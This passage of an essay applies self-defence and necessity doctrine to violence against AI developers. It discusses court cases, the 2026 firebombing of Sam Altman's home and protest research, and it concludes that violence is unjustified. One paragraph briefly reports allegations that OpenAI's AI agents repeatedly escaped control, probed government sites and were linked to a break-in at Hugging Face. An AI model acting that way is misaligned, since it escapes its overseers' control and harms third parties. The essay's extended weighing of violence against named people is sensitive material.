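American federal courts are stricter. Under the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, a defendant may put necessity to the jury only if his evidence, read as favourably to him as possible, establishes every element. The same court went further in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), after protesters against American policy in El Salvador splashed fake blood around a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, and obstructed its work. It held that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking one law to protest against a different law or policy. The judges reasoned that a policy Congress has lawfully adopted is not a harm courts can recognise, that obstructing a tax office will not end that policy, and that a lawful alternative always exists because Congress can change its mind.

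On this reasoning Kaufmyn would have had no defence in a federal court, since she was not protesting the law of trespass. But in their last step the judges overlook that Congress, which can always change its mind, may not do so in time.

Some state courts have treated whether lawful means remained as a question of evidence. In October 2016 climate activists known as the "valve turners" briefly shut off pipelines carrying oil from Canada into four northern states. Judges in Montana and North Dakota refused to let them plead necessity, and juries convicted them. Minnesota's courts allowed the plea, but the jury never considered it because the trial judge acquitted the defendants in 2018, finding that prosecutors had not proved any damage. In Washington a jury that had not heard the defence convicted Ken Ward of burglary. An appeal court overturned the conviction in *State v. Ward* (2019), holding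 that he should have been allowed to present evidence of necessity, including evidence that years of lawful campaigning had failed.

Ward's case is the most encouraging of these for people who fear AI. But he won only the right to make his argument, and he could point to decades of climate science and failed campaigns. Other judges have found even climate change too remote. The Canary reported that the British judge in a trial over damaged screens at Heathrow airport ruled out necessity and self-defence because the threat was not proximate enough and damaging the screens was too far removed from it. A protester against AI faces both difficulties and has less evidence about when the harm will come.

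### Ranking the available means

Lawyers ask whether a defendant had an adequate alternative, while philosophers rank the alternatives. Lazar defines force as unnecessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would see a less harmful option that spares enough harm to justify any extra risk to the victims. This harm is "morally weighted", so an injury to someone who is not liable counts for more than the same injury to an attacker.

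In one of McMahan's examples, a woman can either kill a man who is trying to murder her and escape unhurt, or stop him without harming him and suffer a painful bruise. Killing him would spare her only the bruise, and nobody may kill to avoid a bruise. If the gentler method would break both her legs, killing him might be necessary.

The case is harder if she can avoid the bruise only by letting an innocent bystander suffer it. McMahan thinks she should still let the murderer live. On this view, it can be better to impose a small harm on an innocent person than a large one on a guilty person. This bears on the choice between regulating a developer and injuring him. If a regulator delays a useful product, many innocent customers have to wait for it. McMahan's example suggests that it is fairer for them to bear this inconvenience than for a culpable developer to bear a serious injury.

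When there are more than two options, McMahan compares them in pairs, although he admits that this may go wrong, because A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Someone considering breaking the law can count only what the crime would add to the best lawful course, just as the attacker could count only what he added to a regulator's inspections. That course can combine several actions, since one person can campaign, give money, support a lawsuit and report what he knows in the same year. Crime can also reduce his lawful options, as when a stay-away order bars a protester from standing outside the offices.

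In *Killing and Rescuing* (2020), Kieran Oberman argues that the alternatives to killing an attacker include saving someone other than the victim instead, without killing anyone. Most writers would call the killing necessary if nothing else would save that victim. If Oberman is right, someone who wants to protect humanity by force must also consider what he could do peacefully about pandemics or hunger. His argument is more plausible for a stranger choosing whom to help than for a victim fighting for her own life.

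### Whether needless force wrongs the developer

McMahan holds that needless force wrongs even a murderer. Philosophers call this view internalism, because it makes necessity part of liability, and they call its opponents externalists. McMahan now allows that there may be exceptions when a milder method is slightly less likely to succeed.

Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong take a middle position in *Necessity, Moral Liability, and Defensive Harm* (2012). They think an attacker forfeits the claims that would ordinarily protect him from a defender, but keeps the humanitarian claim every person has against suffering harm for no purpose. A defender who breaks an attacker's arm when a locked door would have stopped him therefore wrongs the attacker, though presumably less gravely than if the attacker had threatened nobody.

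Their account explains more than either rival. It allows that the attacker has a complaint, without implying that he is in the same position as an innocent person. The dispute affects whether anyone owes an injured developer an apology or compensation, but on all three accounts it is wrong to injure him needlessly.

### Why imminence matters

Criminal law usually allows force only against an imminent attack. Legal theorists test this rule with the case of a kidnapper who tells his captive that he will kill her in a week. She has a chance to kill him today, when he brings her food, and might not get another. Most people think it is permissible for her to take it. If they are right, imminence seems to matter mainly because a distant threat usually leaves time for a better option, and to stop mattering when there is none.

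Ferzan, who defends the culpability account of liability, disagrees. In *Defending Imminence* (2004), she argues that an imminent attack shows that someone has become an aggressor. Before that, he may have hostile plans but has not acted on them, and people often abandon their plans.

The kidnapping case gives opponents of AI a serious argument. By the time a catastrophe was imminent, a very capable system might be beyond anyone's control, so the last chance to prevent it could come years earlier. On Ferzan's view the argument fails, at least against developers who have not begun anything that resembles an attack. If imminence is only a stand-in for necessity, the argument could succeed in principle. But people who fear AI, unlike the captive, have telephones, lawyers and votes, so they would have to show that their lawful means will run out before the danger becomes obvious.

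### Destroying property

Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, defends some destruction of property as defence of others. He argues that runaway climate change will severely harm many people, and that certain companies culpably and wrongly contribute a great deal to it. On his view, culpable wrongdoers are liable to proportionate and effective defensive harm, which anyone may in principle inflict on the victims' behalf. Destroying the companies' property is a harm that can meet both conditions, so there is some justification for it. In a particular case, other considerations may outweigh this justification, such as danger to bystanders, a public backlash, or higher fuel prices that hurt the poor.

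Most of the argument relies on claims that philosophers of self-defence widely accept, but its most contentious step is to replace necessity with a weaker "efficacy" condition. Arridge describes a victim who can stop her attacker either by hitting him hard or by tickling him with a feather, because he is extremely ticklish. She could hardly know that the feather would work, so it seems wrong to say that she must try it, or that she wrongs him by hitting him. Arridge concludes that a harm can be effective enough to be justified even if a milder method would have worked. He adds that peaceful protest and gradual reform might stop the companies but are less likely to work than sabotage, and that his condition may permit sabotage where strict necessity would not.

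The feather example refutes only a crude version of necessity. On Lazar's definition, the victim may hit her attacker, because a reasonable person with her evidence would not rely on a feather for her safety. McMahan's version also takes into account the feather's lower chance of success. On either version, Arridge's conclusion depends on whether sabotage offers enough extra protection to justify its extra harm. He describes two ways it might work, by halting a polluting activity directly and by frightening investors, but he leaves the question of its general effectiveness to historians and economists. He has shown at most that sabotage could be justified if the evidence showed that it offers that much extra protection.

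Arridge's argument is weaker still when applied to AI. Oil companies sell a product that does harm whenever people burn it, and they have known this for decades. Most AI systems have killed nobody, and experts disagree about whether later ones will. Arridge also assumes that the companies are culpable, whereas an AI developer may honestly believe that his work makes people safer. Arridge is writing about the property of large organisations, so his argument does not support hurting the people who work for them.

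### From petition to injury

The measures open to an opponent differ in how much harm they do and how easily that harm can be undone. A petition harms nobody. A strike or boycott costs the company money, but nobody has a right to another person's labour or custom. A blockade also costs money and infringes the rights of people trying to enter their workplace, though it usually ends within hours. Destroying equipment causes a larger loss and may endanger people nearby, but the owner can replace the equipment, whereas a serious injury can't be fully reversed.

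On McMahan's method, each step up this scale needs its own justification. A person who has shown that petitions do not work has a reason to consider a strike, but not to break windows. A company that loses an afternoon's work to a blockade may be liable for the danger, but the receptionist behind the chained door is not. Blockades therefore need a lesser-evil justification as well as a claim that the company is liable. That justification is easier to give when bystanders are delayed by only an hour.

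Protesters can also have reasons for obstruction other than defence. Many philosophers think that someone who openly breaks a minor law and accepts the punishment may be drawing attention to an injustice, not claiming to have averted it. This is a more promising justification for a sit-in than necessity, but it doesn't justify violence, which intimidates people instead of persuading them.

### What remained lawful in late 2026

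Opponents of dangerous AI development have more lawful options than they had when Stop AI first blocked the doors. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

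California's law on transparency in frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of such dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has also barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers, a much narrower harm.

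Private lawsuits are less promising. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* considers, under a sceptical headline, whether anyone can sue before a disaster happens. A plaintiff who merely fears a future catastrophe may meet the same obstacle that Wagner met when he tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider. Even if a plaintiff has a recognised grievance, the court may never consider the danger. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its promise to remain a nonprofit, ABC News reported that the judge told the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

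Governments can sue over harms that have already happened. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack. The report comes from a small outlet, and no court has tested the allegations. A lawsuit of this kind could still force the company to produce documents that no outsider has seen.

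In September 2026, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that the Federal Trade Commission was also examining the leading laboratories. That month, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened his own inquiry.

Employees can speak out or refuse to work. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking companies not to silence critics and to let staff report dangers anonymously. California's law now provides some of the protections they asked for.

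Companies have also stopped some of their own work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and promised not to resume until it was confident of its safeguards. These pauses show that stopping is feasible, but they are weak protection on their own because each company decides when its pause ends.

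### Too slow, or captured by the industry

Critics may reply that this list is misleading. Laws take years to write, regulators rely on the companies for information, and the industry can spend heavily on lobbying. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers, said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that the companies' published risk ratings are "all marketing". That may be too sweeping, but a company that rates its own safety has an obvious interest in a good rating.

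The objection that lawful means would fail is legitimate, because a remedy that cannot work is not an alternative. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2764. Escape* (2025) sets a useful standard for a prisoner who escapes because of a threat of violence. If he had time to complain, general distrust of prison governors is not enough, and he must show a history of complaints that nobody acted on, so that a reasonable person would expect further complaints to fail.

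Similar evidence about AI would concern particular warnings and refusals. To show that the law is too slow, critics would have to show that the danger would be out of control before a legal remedy could take effect. They could look at how long regulators take to order a company to act after receiving an incident report, and whether the order comes before the release it was meant to prevent. Regulatory capture is harder to prove. Lobbying money is a reason for suspicion, but a regulator may side with a company because the company is right. Better evidence would be that officials repeatedly overruled their own technical staff without giving reasons, left serious violations unpunished, or dropped investigations after industry pressure.

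The record in 2026 is mixed. New York's law is not yet in force, and nobody knows whether the European Commission will use its strongest powers. But if YAC News is right, California sued about four months after the break-in, which is fast for a government. Leahy said that most people he met in Congress had not heard about the danger and were often very concerned when they did. If so, many lawmakers have yet to hear the case, and they have not refused to listen. Stop AI's members seem to agree. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that they had begun demonstrating outside City Hall because its politicians are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

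Stronger evidence that lawful means had failed would still not justify violence. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), which set California's rule on prison escapes, two women escaped after the authorities did nothing about their several complaints of threatened sexual assault. The court held that the women could plead necessity, but limited the defence to prisoners who used no force against staff or other innocent people and who reported to the authorities as soon as they were safe.

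## The firebombing of Sam Altman's home: force that does not remove the threat

Even if every lawful means had failed, force could count as defence only if it would reduce the danger. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prominent campaigners against advanced AI condemned the attack, and some added that such violence could not prevent what they fear.

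### The attack and the charges

The attack set fire to an exterior gate, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Authorities allege that the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas there. The attack injured nobody, and by early May officials had not said whether Altman was home at the time.

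Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain detained* reported that the man faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Prosecutors describe a planned attempt on Altman's life. His lawyers say that he was in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors have charged him excessively. A judge kept him in custody as a danger to the public but accepted that he might be seriously ill.

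On 8 July the court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reported that the defendant's lawyer attributed his behaviour to acute psychosis. No court had by then decided whether he was guilty. Whether such an attack could ever be justified does not depend on who committed it or on their state of mind.

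Two days after the fire, police arrested a man and a woman over a gunshot from a car passing Altman's home. SFist's *Two Arrested In Shooting Near Sam Altman’s Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that officers booked them on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. Police had not confirmed that the two incidents were connected, according to The Federal's *Gunfire near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*.

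PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, condemned the firebombing and all other violence and intimidation. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years but had held no role and attended no events. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI, the group that blockaded OpenAI's doors, also condemned the violence. Stop AI said the suspect had joined its online forum and stopped using it after learning that talk of violence would get him banned.

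### The prospect of success

A harm is defensive only if it helps to avert a threat. Suppose a crime boss wants a witness dead and has sent three gunmen, each ready to take over if the one before him is shot. The witness can shoot the first. If the second needs a minute to reach her and the police are close, the delay may save her life. If no help is coming and she cannot escape, shooting the first gunman only means that another one kills her. Philosophers say that her defence then has no prospect of success.

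Defensive force need not be certain to succeed. A woman with one chance in twenty of fighting off a murderer may try, because she would otherwise die and he is to blame for that. But the smaller the chance, the less force it can justify, and if the chance is zero, there is no benefit to weigh against the harm. Unlike necessity, this condition rules out force that achieves nothing even when nothing milder would work.

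The existence of replacements hardly affects what a developer is responsible for, but it greatly affects what anyone would achieve by injuring him. He cannot excuse himself by saying that somebody else would do his job, just as a helper at the bath cannot excuse himself by saying that somebody else would have poured his litre. McMahan's view that not even a murderer is liable to harm that would save nobody can therefore seem too generous to wrongdoers who work in large groups. But the view protects them because harming them would be useless, even though they remain responsible for what they do.

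### Who would do the work instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argued after the attack that such violence would not remove the threat. If the head of a leading laboratory decided to stop, he says, the owners would replace him. If the owners closed the laboratory, other companies would hire its researchers and buy its computer chips. He adds that partial success helps in other campaigns, since one fewer coal-fired power station means slightly less warming. But if any laboratory anywhere can build the system that kills everyone, stopping 5 per cent of the research gives everyone a little more time rather than saving 5 per cent of the people.

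OpenAI's history suggests that removing its chief executive would not stop its work. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the company named an interim chief executive the same day. Microsoft soon offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and within a week he was back in charge of OpenAI. The board had acted lawfully and had more power over the company than any outsider, yet it failed to keep Altman out, let alone stop the work.

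Yudkowsky may overstate the point, because some people are harder to replace than others, and even a short delay would be useful if governments and researchers used it to make AI safer. But under the formula for risk removed, a delay counts in an attacker's favour only to the extent that it lowers the chance of catastrophe. The attacker would have to know that the time would be used well, and violence makes that less likely.

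Threats and attacks may make AI companies less open to scrutiny. In November 2025, Goldman reports, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to kill people there. He had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during a dispute in which he allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders, and Stop AI says it removed him that year. A company that expects attacks has good reason to guard its buildings, hide the names of its staff and treat strangers with suspicion. It may then be less willing to admit outside inspectors or talk to its critics. Employees who share the critics' worries may also be less willing to say so, for fear of appearing to side with people who threaten their colleagues.

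Another reason is that politicians who might have supported a pause in AI development may not want to be associated with a cause that voters connect with firebombs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke. She told Goldman she then had to spend her time answering questions about a man she did not know.

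The danger could even increase. A victim's successor might care less about safety, and rival companies might use the confusion to get ahead. It is hard to say how likely either is. The attack didn't prevent governments from investigating the industry later in 2026, and OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, though because of the break-in at Hugging Face, not the attack. But the possibility of a worse successor or of rivals getting ahead still counts against an attacker.

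Yudkowsky concludes that only law can solve the problem. A ban has to work everywhere, because a superhuman system in another country would be as deadly as one across the street, and a lone attacker cannot impose a ban on the whole world. Yudkowsky accepts that governments might have to enforce a treaty by force. He distinguishes this from individual violence partly because people can avoid being hurt by learning what a law forbids and obeying it.

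He also compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which will not work however sure the parent is of the diagnosis. The comparison is not quite fair, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while a chief executive has something to do with AI. A better parallel is a man who tries to end smoking by attacking one cigarette manufacturer. The manufacturer does contribute to the harm, but its customers would switch to another brand.

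Others who fear AI thought it a mistake to rely on arguments that violence doesn't work. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the violence immoral and ineffective, and adds that it would be immoral even if it were effective. This avoids the unpleasant suggestion that people oppose murder only because it doesn't work. A theory of defensive harm that accepts lesser-evil justifications cannot go quite so far. But Mowshowitz's rule may be better to live by, because people who are considering violence are poor judges of whether it will work.

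### What research on protest suggests

Yudkowsky says that nonviolent movements succeed more often. The best-known evidence is Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compares 323 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. These campaigns aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupying power or win independence, which is very different from regulating an industry. The comparison may also make violence look less effective than it is, because people are more likely to take up arms against a brutal state that would have crushed a peaceful movement too.

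Omar Wasow tried to get around this problem in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States. Whether people riot may depend on how voters already feel, so he used rainfall, which keeps people indoors whatever their politics, to estimate the effect of the April 1968 riots. He concluded that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans that year, probably enough to decide the presidential election. Counties near nonviolent protests gave the Democrats a slightly larger share of the vote.

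Not all the evidence supports this. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that support for liberal policies in local ballots rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, apparently because the riot led more people to vote. Orazani and colleagues (2021) did a meta-analysis of experiments in which people read about protest movements and then said how far they supported them. Nonviolence raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small but clear effect. The estimated effect of violence was −0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so violence may have made no difference. These experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a description, which may be a poor guide to what lawmakers do after a real attack.

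Extremists may also make moderates look reasonable. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg told people about movements with a moderate and a radical group. When the radicals used more extreme tactics, support for the moderates increased. Those tactics did not include attempts to kill anyone, and the effect depends on the public being able to tell the two groups apart. After the April attack, some commentators tried to persuade people that the campaigners were all alike.

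Campaigners who say violence always backfires therefore claim more than the research shows. But none of these studies was about an attack by one person on the head of a company, and the evidence that violence sometimes helps comes from a riot over injustices that many local voters already recognised. That evidence gives an attacker no good reason to believe he would make a catastrophe less likely.

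### Whether believers ought to be violent

Some people who want AI to develop faster have taunted its opponents for staying peaceful. They argue that anyone who really thought a few companies were about to kill everyone would do more than wave placards. Some of them conclude that the fears are insincere, and others that the fears are too dangerous to express, because anyone who took them seriously would become violent.

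Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes critically about groups like PauseAI, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious people even if it never calls for violence. This psychological claim could well be true of a few people even if their reasoning for violence is bad. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies extremism directed at technology, warned against confusing campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He suggested that ignoring the campaigners' concerns could itself feed resentment. PauseAI similarly argues that a peaceful movement gives frightened people something to do. Even so, anyone who speaks about extinction has some reason to say that violence would not help, as most of the leading campaigners now do.

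The other claim is about logic: that belief in the danger commits a person to violence. The argument moves from "AI may well kill everyone" to "I should attack someone who builds it", and to get there it also needs these premises:

1. The person attacked is liable to the injury, or inflicting it is the lesser evil.
2. Injuring him would make the catastrophe substantially less likely.
3. No better means is available, including lawful ones.
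4. The harm to everybody else, such as his family and guards, is proportionate.
5. A private person may use force in such a case.

Somebody can be certain that AI is dangerous and reject all five premises. Believing more strongly in the danger does not support the second premise. If a woman raises her estimate of the chance of extinction from 10 to 90 per cent, attacking a developer whom another would replace would still remove none of the risk. Her higher estimate gives her a much stronger reason to look for something that would reduce it.

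Yudkowsky points out that many people after 1945 also expected a nuclear war, and they worked for treaties and inspections instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity. Critics may reply that those treaties came after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and that an AI catastrophe might come without such warnings. That is a reason to doubt that treaties will come in time, but it does not make attacking a mine owner any more useful.

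Even if the belief that advanced AI would kill people did imply that violence was right, that would not make the belief false. Whether AI would kill people depends on the AI, not on whether someone could use the belief to justify violence.

### The parallel with abortion

Opponents of abortion have faced the same challenge for decades. In July 1994 Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister, shot dead John Britton, a doctor who performed abortions, and James Barrett, a volunteer who was escorting him, outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida. Hill had publicly justified such killings as the defence of unborn children. The trial judge did not let him present that defence, the jury convicted him, and Florida executed him in 2003.

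Many people asked how anyone who thought abortion was murder could object to what Hill did. In December 1994 *First Things*, a religious magazine opposed to abortion, published a symposium on the killing of abortionists. The legal philosopher Robert George contributed a satire in which he was personally opposed to killing abortionists but unwilling to impose his view on others, mocking politicians who say this about abortion. The satire depends on both killings being wrong, so it is no reply to someone who thinks that killing an abortionist would prevent abortions.

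A better answer is that Hill's argument also left out premises. Judith Thomson argued in 1971 that a fetus could have a right to life without having a right to use a woman's body. If she was right, a person could grant that a fetus is one of us and still deny that the doctor was violating its rights. Even someone who thinks the doctor was violating them can hold that he acted in good faith, which on some accounts protects him from liability, or that the law was the right way to stop him.

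In one respect Hill had a stronger argument than an attacker who fears AI. He could point to particular abortions that Britton was due to perform that morning, whereas nobody can point to a particular catastrophe that a developer will cause. But women could go to other doctors. In *Aftershocks* (2011), a study of attacks on American clinics between 1973 and 2003, Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer found that violence reduced abortions in the areas where it happened, but that the overall effect was much smaller once they allowed for women who travelled elsewhere. AI research seems at least as easy to move, since companies already compete for the same researchers.

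The violence also harmed peaceful opponents of abortion. In May 1994, a year after another gunman murdered a doctor in Pensacola, Congress made it a federal crime to obstruct the entrance to a clinic. The law covers sit-ins as well as attacks, so protesters who had never hurt anyone now risked federal prosecution for what many of them had considered a modest act of civil disobedience.

### Defending one's honour

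It may still seem wrong to tell a victim that she must not fight back just because she will lose. The witness from the earlier example has nowhere to go. Most people would not blame her for shooting the first gunman, and many would say that she does nothing wrong. Yet the shot will not save her, so it seems to fail the condition of success.

Daniel Statman sets out this puzzle in *On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense* (2008). He answers that attackers threaten their victims' honour as well as their lives. By fighting back, a victim shows that she is not merely an object for others to use, and she can succeed in this even if she dies. The usual historical example is the Warsaw ghetto uprising of 1943. Its fighters had almost no hope of defeating the German forces that had come to deport the remaining Jews to their deaths, but few people would say they were wrong to resist.

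Helen Frowe's position makes the puzzle harder to avoid. In *Defensive Killing* (2014) she argues that a person can be liable to more harm than is necessary, but only if the harm is a means of averting the threat, so nobody is liable to an injury that averts nothing. She could reply that real victims seldom know that resistance is hopeless. That is true and covers many cases, but not the one in which the witness does know. Statman's answer covers that case, but it needs a limit. If honour alone could justify killing, it would be permissible to kill over an insult, or to kill an attacker who had already surrendered. Honour seems to justify serious violence only against people who are in the middle of committing a grave and deliberate wrong.

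Someone who fears AI might say that developers show contempt for humanity by gambling with our lives without asking us, and that he would rather resist and fail than submit. His resentment is understandable, and a developer who risks other people's lives for money may well deserve it. But the developer has not chosen him as a victim, as the gunmen have chosen the witness, and may sincerely believe that he is protecting everyone. People can also refuse to submit, and assert their dignity, without burning down a house. They can speak, march, strike and vote, which are choices the ghetto fighters did not have.

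They also had very little to lose by resisting, since the Germans intended to kill them all anyway. If an attack on a developer makes companies more secretive or a good law less likely, everyone else is in greater danger, including people who share the attacker's fears and never asked him to defend their honour.

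## The break-in at RAF Fairford: private force against what the state permits

Someone who has no better way to remove a threat than force may still lack the authority to use it, because most countries leave force to the police and the army except in emergencies. In March 2003, as Britain and the United States prepared to invade Iraq, protesters broke into RAF Fairford, an air base in Gloucestershire that housed American bombers. They injured nobody. They thought the war was a crime and that the law allowed them to hinder it. Their case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which had to consider how far citizens may use force to stop something their own government has decided to do.

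### Whether the war was a crime

According to the House of Lords' judgment in *R v Jones* (2006), on the night of 13 March Margaret Jones and Paul Milling damaged vehicles that served the bombers. Prosecutors accused three other people of trying or planning to damage aircraft or the runway five days later. Another protester cut through the fence, and fourteen more trespassed at Marchwood, a military port in Hampshire, where they stopped the loading of ships for the Middle East. The bombing of Baghdad began on 20 March.

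The protesters relied mainly on the Criminal Law Act 1967, which lets a person use reasonable force to prevent a crime. The crime they had in mind was aggression, the unlawful use of war as an instrument of national policy, for which the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders.

All five judges accepted that aggression is a crime in international law, but held that it is not one in English law and that the 1967 Act covers only English crimes. One reason was the democratic principle that only Parliament can now create crimes. Its 2001 Act giving effect to the treaty behind the International Criminal Court covered genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but left out aggression. The other reason was that a court trying someone for aggression would have to decide whether the state itself had acted criminally, and English judges have long refused to review decisions to go to war.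 The judges did not say whether invading Iraq was a crime. The High Court followed their ruling in *R (oao Al Rabbat) v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (2017).

This part of the ruling does little to answer the protesters' moral argument. If the war was unjust, the bombers were about to kill people in Iraq who had lost none of their rights, regardless of what Parliament had left out of a statute. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, added that only leaders can commit the crime of aggression, so the people loading ships at Marchwood were almost certainly not committing it. The law is narrower than McMahan's theory of liability, on which ordinary soldiers who contribute to an unjust war can lose their right to life.

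### The only lawman in town

Lord Hoffmann also thought that even if aggression had been an English crime, and the protesters had honestly believed it was about to happen, their use of force would have been unreasonable. He objected that they wanted the court to judge each of them like "the sheriff in a Western, the only law man in town". Their account of their actions would have suited a member of the French Resistance sabotaging a German airfield, who owed the occupiers no loyalty. But the protesters lived in a democracy with its own police and courts.

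Hoffmann said that a person may use force if a serious unlawful injury is imminent and there is no time to call for help. If the police cannot come, a person in danger may take reasonable steps to protect himself. Hoffmann cited a case in which the police had declined to remove protesters who were obstructing a survey for a nuclear power station. The Court of Appeal held that the electricity board could use reasonable force against them, although one judge suggested a barbed-wire fence instead. A citizen who merely wants the law enforced for the good of the community has less freedom. He can ask a court to order the police to act, and if that fails he must persuade politicians.

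The state may also refuse to act because it considers the activity lawful. Hoffmann allowed no private force in that case. His example was a group that had threatened to dig up genetically modified crops, claiming to protect the public. The government had licensed the crops and clearly would not stop anyone growing them, but the Court of Appeal held that protecting the public was the government's responsibility. The group could challenge the licence in court or campaign to change the law. An opponent of AI who attacked a company for doing something legal would be in the same position, even if he were right about the danger.

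Hoffmann gave a practical reason for such a strict rule. He quoted a Scottish judge who had pointed out that people who want their own opinion to prevail over everyone else's may or may not be decent and intelligent. A court cannot write an exception that only wise people will use. The unilateralist's curse supports him, since the person who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the danger.

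The argument is weaker where the courts will not hear the dispute. Hoffmann said that courts should settle whether an action is lawful, but held that they could not inquire into the decision to go to war. The Fairford protesters could therefore appeal only to Parliament, and the House of Commons backed the war on 18 March, five days after Jones and Milling broke in. The protesters lost a vote rather than being denied one, which counts against them. But the Iraqis whose lives were at stake had no vote in Britain, so it is hard to say that British democracy settled the matter fairly for them.

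Hoffmann did not strictly need this reasoning to dismiss the appeals, but three of the other judges agreed with it. Bingham did not discuss it.

### Hoffmann's bargain

Although Hoffmann refused the protesters a justification, he praised civil disobedience and mentioned the suffragettes. He described an understanding in which protesters limit the damage they do and accept their punishment, while the police and prosecutors show restraint and magistrates take the protesters' consciences into account in sentencing. *Necessity, Non‐Violent Direct Activism, and the Stansted 15* (Cammiss, Hayes and Doherty, 2022) calls this "Hoffmann's Bargain" and argues that the courts are wrong to refuse such protesters a defence of necessity. The Stansted 15 were activists who entered Stansted Airport in 2017 to stop a flight deporting about 60 people to West Africa. The Court of Appeal overturned their convictions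 in 2021 because the trial judge had misdirected the jury about the offence, but it followed *Jones* in rejecting necessity.

The trials of the Fairford five had mixed results. The Lords' decision had left them some arguments, including the claim that they were preventing war crimes, which are crimes in English law. In May 2007 a jury unanimously acquitted Toby Olditch and Philip Pritchard, who had argued that they were trying to prevent civilian deaths (Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, 2007). Peace News reported that a judge formally acquitted Josh Richards after a jury failed to agree at his retrial. A jury convicted Jones and Milling, and according to BBC News' *Pair guilty over break-in at base*, Milling received a conditional discharge and had to pay £250 in costs.

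The bargain looks less dependable now. In August 2024 activists raided the Israeli company Elbit Systems' arms factory at Filton, near Bristol. The Bristol Cable reported that the trial judge would not let them argue that trying to prevent genocide in Gaza gave them a lawful excuse. Some defendants had spent more than 500 days in prison before a verdict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Acquittal of Palestine Action Protesters Spotlights UK's Protest Crackdown* (2026). In June 2026 the Morning Star's *Hundreds-strong protest outside court where judge jails Filton Four* (2026) reported prison sentences for four people. The comparison with the Marchwood protesters is rough because the Filton defendants had faced more serious charges.

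Even if both sides kept the bargain, a protester would get less than she claims. If she says she acted in defence of others, she is claiming that she did nothing wrong and deserves no punishment. A court that gives her a lenient sentence because she was sincere still does not accept that claim.

### Why the state claims a monopoly

Hoffmann quoted the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state in 1918 as the body that claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. His definition does not explain why anyone should respect that claim. Philosophers have offered several explanations, which differ on what is wrong with private force.

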